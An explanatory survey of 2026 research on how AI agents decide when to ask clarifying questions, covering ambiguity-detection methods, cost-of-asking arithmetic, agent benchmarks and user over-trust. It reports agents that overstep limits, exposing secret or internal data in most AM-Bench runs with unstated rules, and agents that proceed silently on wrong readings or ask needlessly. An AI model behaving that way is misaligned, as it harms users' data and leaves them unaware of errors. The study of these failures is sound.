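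In *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) reword questions with fixed rules instead of a language model, because a model that rewrites an ambiguous request may settle its meaning in the process. The rules swap a word for a dictionary synonym, expand "who's" to "who is", put "Hey so" at the front, or change "when" to "at what time". The researchers then collect a model's answers to the original and reworded questions, and treat disagreement among the answers as a sign of ambiguity.

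Two versions of the method had average AUCs of 0.61 to 0.64 across four datasets, depending on the model family, compared with 0.57 to 0.59 for the best competing method. When the researchers had a language model paraphrase the questions instead, the AUC on one set of image questions fell from 0.71 to 0.64. The model's answers also varied less, which is consistent with the concern that paraphrasing removes ambiguity.

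The same edits could test a clarification model directly. The team would apply them to all four versions of each booking and count how often the model changes its decision about whether to ask. If an edit doesn't change the possible readings, any change in the decision beyond the model's normal variation between runs must come from the wording.

People would have to check that condition, because the rules take synonyms from a word's most common sense. If an ambiguity depends on a word with two senses, the synonym may resolve it. Chen and colleagues report that the edited texts stayed very similar to the originals. But for written questions, they compared the full text, including any passage, so changing one word would barely affect the score.

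The method detects ambiguity poorly in written questions, where its AUC ranged from 0.50 to 0.65. It did better on one set of image questions: with Gemma 3 27B, it flagged 376 of 540 ambiguous questions and 46 of 180 clear ones. Nearly all the ambiguous questions it missed contained a reference such as "that one", and the model often chose a single object regardless of the wording. Of the 46 false alarms, 22 were counting questions, where answers can vary because the model counts badly.

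### Removing a suspected cue

To find out whether a trained model uses a particular cue, a team has to test the model as well as the data. *UNMASK* describes a procedure for doing this with text classifiers:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false.
2. A statistical test keeps the patterns that go with a particular label, and a second portion of the data has to confirm the result.
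3. The researchers look at examples that have the pattern but a different correct label. If the classifier predicts the associated label unusually often there, it may be relying on the pattern.
4. Another language model edits the pattern out while preserving the meaning, and the researchers measure how the classifier's prediction changes.

For clarification, the last measurement would be

Δp = P(ask | cue removed) − P(ask | cue present)

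The request "Marino's Fri 7.30pm, 4 ppl" is clear in a town with one Marino's. The edited version makes the same request in a full sentence. If the probability that the model asks a clarifying question falls from 0.8 to 0.1, Δp is −0.7, and the terse wording was causing most of the needless questions.

On natural language inference, the procedure found ten patterns in the training data. BERT relied on nine of them, but RoBERTa, a related model trained on the same data, relied on only six. Neither model used the pattern in which the premise contains "always" or "every" and the hypothesis contains "never" or "no", although it raised the odds of its label tenfold. An audit of a clarification dataset therefore can't show which cues a model has learned from it, and two models trained on the same degraded prompts may need separate tests.

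In a check of 100 edits, the original label still held for only 94. When several patterns occur together, the procedure removes them together, so the measured effect is an upper limit on the effect of each one. The procedure also can't find cues that a short program can't express, such as the style of the model that rewrote the requests.

A missing name is particularly hard to test this way, because restoring it often resolves the ambiguity too. If "it" in "Book it for Friday" could mean either of two restaurants, replacing "it" with "the Anchor" removes both the cue and the second reading. The team needs names that stay ambiguous, such as "Marino's" in a town with two branches.

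### Tracing the behaviour to training examples

Training-data attribution starts from a behaviour and looks for the examples that taught it. A common tool is the influence function, which estimates how much a behaviour would change if one training example *z* counted slightly more:

I(*z*) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*, θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, f is a measure of the behaviour, such as the log-probability of a clarifying question, and L is the training loss on the example *z*. H describes how the total training loss curves around the current weights. The symbol ∇ gives the direction in which a quantity rises fastest as the weights change. The influence is positive if lowering the loss on *z* would also make the behaviour more likely.

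A team could rank the clarification training examples by how much they influence the model's clarifying questions about long ambiguous requests. If the top examples varied in length but all had several readings, that would count in favour of the model tracking ambiguity. If most of them shared the same phrasing, that would suggest it was matching a cue.

An influence ranking is weak evidence by itself, as Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. They used influence scores to trace abstention to fine-tuning examples in four models with between one and seven billion parameters. They then selected the 2.5% of examples with the most positive or most negative influence and retrained each model without them or with their weight doubled. The effects were small and inconsistent, and abstention sometimes moved opposite to the direction the scores predicted.

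Changing the responses in the examples worked much better. When Luo and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the responses with abstentions, the models abstained more. Replacing the responses with attempted answers made the models abstain less. Both changes had larger effects than the same edits to randomly chosen examples. The ranking was useful for choosing which examples to edit, although it hadn't predicted the effect of removing them.

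The increase was largest for questions with unknown answers or false premises, the kinds used to compute influence, and much smaller for questions with underspecified context. The experiment also leaves each prompt's wording and meaning unchanged, so it can't show which of the two the model connected to the new response. The team would have to give the retrained model the four versions of each booking to find out.

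### When every answer agrees

Some methods avoid human labels by asking a model the same thing several times and treating a request as ambiguous only if the answers differ. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, show how this fails. One programming task is to return the largest value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly wrote programs that returned the largest number of any kind, but the task's tests require the largest whole number. The programs all used the same interpretation, which the task's developer hadn't intended.

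Richter and Papadakis call this agreement on a single reading semantic collapse. They tested three models on damaged descriptions of 378 short programming tasks, drawing ten programs per task. For 50% to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of damage, all ten programs gave the same results on the benchmark's test inputs. For 23% to 55% of the tasks, all ten gave the same results and were wrong, compared with about 10% for the original descriptions.

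They also simulated an assistant that asks a question only when its programs disagree. With GPT-4.1-mini, the assistant returned a wrong program without asking on 23% to 50% of the damaged tasks.

Drawing more programs helps, but slowly. If *n* programs agree, we can be 95% confident that the chance of the next one differing is no more than

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

which is about 26% for ten programs. Getting the limit down to 1% takes about 300 programs per task.

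Some of the wrong programs were unavoidable because the damage to the descriptions removed information no model could have guessed. A model's answers can also agree on a wrong program because the problem is hard. On a set of harder competition problems, such agreement was about as common with the original descriptions as with underspecified ones. Agreement is still unreliable as a label, because a model's answers can agree whether the request is clear, ambiguous or too hard.

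In the booking test, the label has to depend on how many branches fit the conversation. If two fit, the request is ambiguous, even if the assistant books Station Road ten times out of ten.

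## What this means for agents that decide when to ask

An assistant that answers "What is the capital of Georgia?" with "Atlanta" shows the user that it took Georgia to mean the US state. An agent, which carries out tasks with software tools, may report only that the task is done. If it books a table at the wrong Marino's, the user may not find out until they arrive.

Users who know that an agent asks when it is unsure can reasonably assume that a request was clear if the agent didn't ask about it. But this assumption is only reliable if the agent is good at detecting ambiguity. An agent that follows surface cues won't ask about ambiguous requests that lack those cues.

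### When a question is worth asking

Let *q* be the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, *L* the cost of acting on a wrong guess, and *k* the cost of a question. If the reply settles the matter, asking pays when

*qL* > *k*

Suppose a question takes the user one minute to answer and a booking at the wrong branch takes 20 minutes to sort out. The agent should then ask whenever *q* is above 5%, the same threshold that Khebour and Krishnaswamy's reward sets. If the mistake would take 200 minutes to sort out, the agent should ask whenever *q* is above 0.5%.

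The burden of asking, *k*, can be more than a minute of typing. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents on long tasks, lists the interruption itself, the delay while the work waits for a reply, and the confidence users lose in an agent that asks too much. The agent may also still be wrong after the reply, with probability *q*′, which shrinks the left side of the rule to (*q* − *q*′)*L*.

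An agent that follows surface cues misjudges *q*. If long, polite requests were nearly always clear in its training data, it may behave as if *q* were 0.1% for one that doesn't specify the branch. With *L* at 20 minutes, the agent would then put the expected loss from guessing at 0.02 minutes, when it is really 10 if both branches are equally likely. Telling the agent that mistakes waste a lot of time doesn't correct its estimate of *q*. Once *L* passed 1,000 minutes, the agent would start to ask about this request, but it would also ask about every clear request that looks the same.

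Some agents estimate *q* explicitly. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) prompts the agent to rate its uncertainty about the request from 0, when the goal specifies every detail, to 1, when critical details are missing. If the rating reaches a set threshold, the agent must ask for clarification. A single threshold suits tasks with similar stakes, but under the rule, the threshold should fall as *L* rises.

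Benchmarks can also omit *L*. *One More Turn, Less Regret* gives a model 1 for identifying what the user meant and 0 otherwise, then subtracts penalties for message length and unhelpful questions. Every misunderstanding loses the same one point, so the score doesn't measure whether a model becomes more careful when more is at stake.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) does vary the stakes. It uses 69 families of tasks in running and deploying software, with versions that differ in how clear the intention is, how precisely the instruction identifies its target, and how far any damage could spread. Across five agent set-ups, unclear targets were the main reason agents acted on the wrong thing, while signs of wider potential damage had only a weak effect. An agent following the rule would have been more cautious when the potential damage was greater.

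### How much silence tells the user

Suppose an agent receives 1,000 requests, of which 100 are ambiguous. Of these, 80 are fluent and 20 are terse. The agent asks needlessly about 5% of the 900 clear requests. Its developer tested it on terse, damaged requests, found that it caught 97% of the ambiguous ones, and expects the same rate in use. The agent does catch 97% of the terse ambiguous requests, but only 20% of the fluent ones.

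| | What the test promised | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous requests it asks about | 97 | 35.4 |
| Ambiguous requests it acts on silently | 3 | 64.6 |
| Clear requests it asks about | 45 | 45 |
| Clear requests it acts on silently | 855 | 855 |
| Share of silent cases that are ambiguous | 0.35% | 7.0% |

Of the cases where the agent stays silent, 64.6/(64.6 + 855), or about 7%, are ambiguous, which is twenty times the share implied by the test results. For an agent that never asked, the share would be 10%, so this agent's silence is barely better evidence that a request is clear.

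The agent asks roughly 80 questions instead of the expected 142, but the developer might miss the problem and assume that users are writing clearer requests. To find it, the developer would need separate detection rates for terse and fluent requests, which the four-version test provides.

### How agents behave when information is missing

The available benchmark evidence on agents comes from general models without special clarification training. It shows how these models behave when they can act, but not how clarification training would change that behavior.

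Pu and colleagues removed information from tasks in three benchmarks. MCP-Atlas tests the use of tools from many services, TheAgentCompany simulates office work, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of software bugs to fix. The researchers then ran agents on each altered task to see whether the missing information mattered. They called a task "outcome-critical" if the agents always failed without the information, "divergent" if results varied, and "benign" if the agents reliably filled it in. This check is a useful safeguard against labelling a request unclear just because information was removed from it.

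The final set has 285 tasks, and agents could ask a simulated user questions. The table shows how often they asked. A judge model also looked for faults in the trials where an agent asked a question, and the last two columns give its verdicts.

| Model | Asked: MCP-Atlas | Asked: TheAgentCompany | Asked: SWE-Bench Pro | Judged to ask needlessly | Judged to ask too little |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
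| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% | 38% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% | 22% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | not tested | 15% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% | 12% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% | 8% | 31% |

Pu and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 asks too much and the Gemini models ask too little. The first conclusion is well supported. The judge's figures for asking too little are similar across models, but they leave out every trial in which an agent asked nothing, and the Gemini models had many such trials.

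Whether GPT-5.2's habit is a fault depends on *k*. On SWE-Bench Pro, asking raised the share of tasks GPT-5.2 solved in at least one of three attempts from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely asked and stayed at 79%. Someone who wants the bug fixed and doesn't mind questions would prefer GPT-5.2.

In another experiment, Pu and colleagues changed what Sonnet 4.5 was told about the user on MCP-Atlas. When the instructions described a busy executive, it asked 124 questions over 300 trials, compared with 186 under the original instructions. Being able to ask raised the share of task steps it completed by 16.7 percentage points, down from 23.3. Questions fell by a third and the gain by 28%, so the agent dropped useful questions almost as readily as useless ones. When the user was said to be sitting and waiting, it asked 266 questions, but the 80 extra ones added only 2.3 points to the original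 gain, so the questions it had left out under the original instructions were mostly less useful than the ones it had asked.

Pu and colleagues observed that vague phrases such as "the file" often led agents to make confident wrong assumptions, whereas deleting the information entirely might let them notice the gap. All 285 tasks in the final set use deletion, so agents may ask about vaguely worded requests less often than the table suggests.

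*AM-Bench* compares ambiguous and missing information directly. It takes 48 tasks and makes the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the rules (what the agent may access or change) either ambiguous or absent. Five models ran every version in each of four harnesses, the programs that assemble a model's input and carry out its tool calls. With full instructions, the agents finished the task in 77.0% of runs and followed the rules in 98.7%.

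| What was unclear | Asked | Finished the task | Kept to the rules | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal, missing | 31.8% | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context, ambiguous | 11.7% | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context, missing | 15.6% | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Rules, ambiguous | 5.8% | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Rules, missing | 4.9% | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

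Nobody replied to the agents' questions, so a run in which an agent asked and sensibly waited counts as unfinished.

The agents asked about a missing goal more than twice as often as about an ambiguous one. They can't do much without a goal, but they can pick one reading of an ambiguous goal and continue. They can also keep working when rules are unclear, and they hardly ever asked about them. The pattern suggests that agents ask mainly when they are stuck, which doesn't help when they can proceed on a wrong reading of the request.

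The evaluation in the last row held agents to rules that nobody had stated, so breaking them isn't necessarily a failure to detect anything. The result still matters to the user who left out the rule. In one combination of model and harness, 134 of 141 runs with missing rules exposed secret or internal data, and 119 of those runs finished the task, so the user would have seen completed work and no questions.

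*AM-Bench* also estimates how often the agents would have succeeded if their questions had been answered. It assigns each run in which the agent asked a question the average result of the same agent with full instructions, and leaves the other runs unchanged because there was no question to answer. Estimated success rises from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal is missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the rules are missing.

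Request rates varied more between harnesses than between models, almost entirely because of one harness, NullClaw. Averaged over the same five models, agents asked in 26.6% of unclear runs in NullClaw and in 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. A developer who measures a clarification model's threshold for asking in one harness therefore can't assume that it will hold in another.

### Separating detection from the work

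If agents carry on without asking because they are busy with the task, a separate component for spotting missing information might help. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) built a multi-agent system that separates detecting missing information from writing code. On underspecified versions of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, it solved 69.40%, compared with 61.20% for a single agent, with both using Claude Sonnet 4.5.

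The gain shows that changing the design can improve results without fine-tuning. *Ask or Assume?* also describes the system's uncertainty as "well-calibrated", because it saved its questions for more complex problems. But an agent that used difficulty as a cue would show the same pattern, and difficulty is not the same as ambiguity. A hard bug can be fully described, and "Book Marino's for Friday" is a simple task with two readings.

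*CONTRA* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports that the *Ask or Assume?* approach often misses necessary questions. On ClarifyCodeBench, with up to five questions allowed per task, the CONTRA method did better with all four coding agents tested. The researchers had an interest in their own method doing well, but the finding is a reason to measure missed questions as well as solved tasks.

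### How often a deployed agent asks

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) compares how often Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for clarification with how often people interrupt it. The comparison covers 500,000 interactive sessions, according to the figure captions reproduced by MarketNews. A blog post by the software company Cosmic reports that, on the most complex goals, Claude Code asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%. Cosmic interprets this as a sign that the agent recognises its own uncertainty.

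The figures don't establish that, because they count the questions Claude Code asked but not the ambiguous requests it acted on without asking. A detection rate can't be calculated without both. Again, Claude Code could be asking more on complex goals because it uses complexity as a cue.

Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents?*, another summary of the data, reports that 35% of the stops were to offer a choice between approaches, 21% to gather diagnostic information, and 13% to clarify vague requests. Some of the choices between approaches will have concerned what the user wanted. But if the 13% also holds for the most complex goals, Claude Code clarified a vague request in only about 2% of turns on those goals.

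People leave agents to work alone much of the time. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90% of work steps pass without intervening. On Anthropic's programming interface, some form of human oversight covered 87% of tool calls for simple tasks and 67% for complex ones. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while success on their hardest tasks doubled. Better work may well justify intervening less, but people then have fewer chances to catch an agent's wrong guess.

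### How people treat an agent that has asked

Asking a question may make people check less. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Half answered two questions about their preferences before the assistant responded, and the other half got a response straight away. Each person saw three responses, two of which broke one of the requirements listed on the screen. For example, if someone said they wanted to install the lock themselves, the faulty response respected that wish but recommended a lock that would take two weeks to arrive, when the deadline was one week.

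The table covers the faulty responses. The last column gives the *p*-value, roughly how often chance alone would produce a difference at least this large. Researchers usually call a result significant if its *p*-value is below 0.05.

| What participants did | Not asked questions | Asked questions | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the whole response unchanged | 39% | 52% | 0.034 |
| Left the faulty paragraph unchanged | 57% | 66% | 0.12 |
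| Named the error when requesting changes | 38% | 30% | 0.14 |
| Said afterwards that they had noticed it | 50% | 40% | 0.075 |

Only the first difference is statistically significant. The second and third are in the same direction but could easily be due to chance, so the study doesn't establish that questions make people worse at finding errors. It does show that people who had answered questions spent less time reviewing a response, an average of 55 seconds compared with 81 seconds for the others. They were also quicker on correct responses.

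People who were asked questions also accepted more of the correct responses, 76% compared with 61%. If accepting a correct response counts as a hit and accepting a faulty one as a false alarm, sensitivity (d′) is about 0.56 without questions and 0.66 with them, while the response criterion (*c*) falls from 0 to about −0.38. The questions mainly made people readier to accept responses. Some of that is reasonable, since the responses now fitted their stated preferences. The experiment can't separate the effect of the better fit from the effect of being asked.

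In the clearest result, people who had answered questions accepted a faulty response more often when the error was in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about (60%) than when it was elsewhere (43%, *p* = 0.019). They also named the error significantly less often (23% versus 37%). Users could have the same misplaced confidence in an agent that asks whether they want to sit inside or outside at Marino's and then books the wrong branch.

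These participants judged text about hypothetical choices, such as picking a flat. The researchers had also selected good questions, which participants rated about 8 out of 10 for usefulness. People might become more suspicious of an agent that asks poor questions, or check more carefully when their own money is at stake.

### When a cue-based asker is good enough

An agent that relies on surface cues may still be better than one that never asks. The invented case can show when. Suppose that a question takes one minute, that the reply always makes the request clear, and that the agent guesses wrong on half of the ambiguous requests it doesn't ask about. The table gives the total minutes lost over the 1,000 requests for three values of *L*.

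| Policy | *L* = 2 minutes | *L* = 20 minutes | *L* = 200 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Ask on surface cues | 145 | 726 | 6,540 |
| Ask about every request | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The cue-based agent is the best of the three when a mistake wastes between about 4.5 and 28.5 minutes. Below that range, its needless questions aren't worth the trouble, and above it, asking every time wastes less time overall. It therefore suits work where mistakes are a nuisance but users can fix them.

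This assumes that users check the agent's work equally carefully under every policy. The cue-based agent makes 32.3 wrong guesses, 35% fewer than the silent agent's 50. If its questions led users to overlook a larger share of the mistakes, that advantage would shrink. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, acceptance of faulty responses rose by a third. A rise of that size here would reduce the advantage to about 14%, and a rise of 55% would eliminate it.

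The agent also does better when requests take familiar forms. If only 20 of the 100 ambiguous requests were fluent and the other 80 terse, it would miss 18.4 of the 100, and about 2% of the requests where it doesn't ask would be ambiguous, instead of 7%. A company whose customers all fill in the same short booking form might see this benefit. It is much less likely with the medical and financial questions that read as complete but lack a decisive fact.

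Actions with serious consequences need a check that doesn't depend on the model's judgment of whether the request was clear. For example, booking software can refuse to pay a deposit while more than one restaurant branch matches the request. The software should also enforce access rules, since the agents in *AM-Bench* rarely asked about them. When a person has to confirm an action, "Shall I go ahead?" makes it easy to say yes without checking the details. Zheng and colleagues suggest having users compare the proposal with their requirements, so the agent could show "Marino's, 12 Harbour Street, Friday, 7.30 pm, table for four" and ask whether each detail is right.
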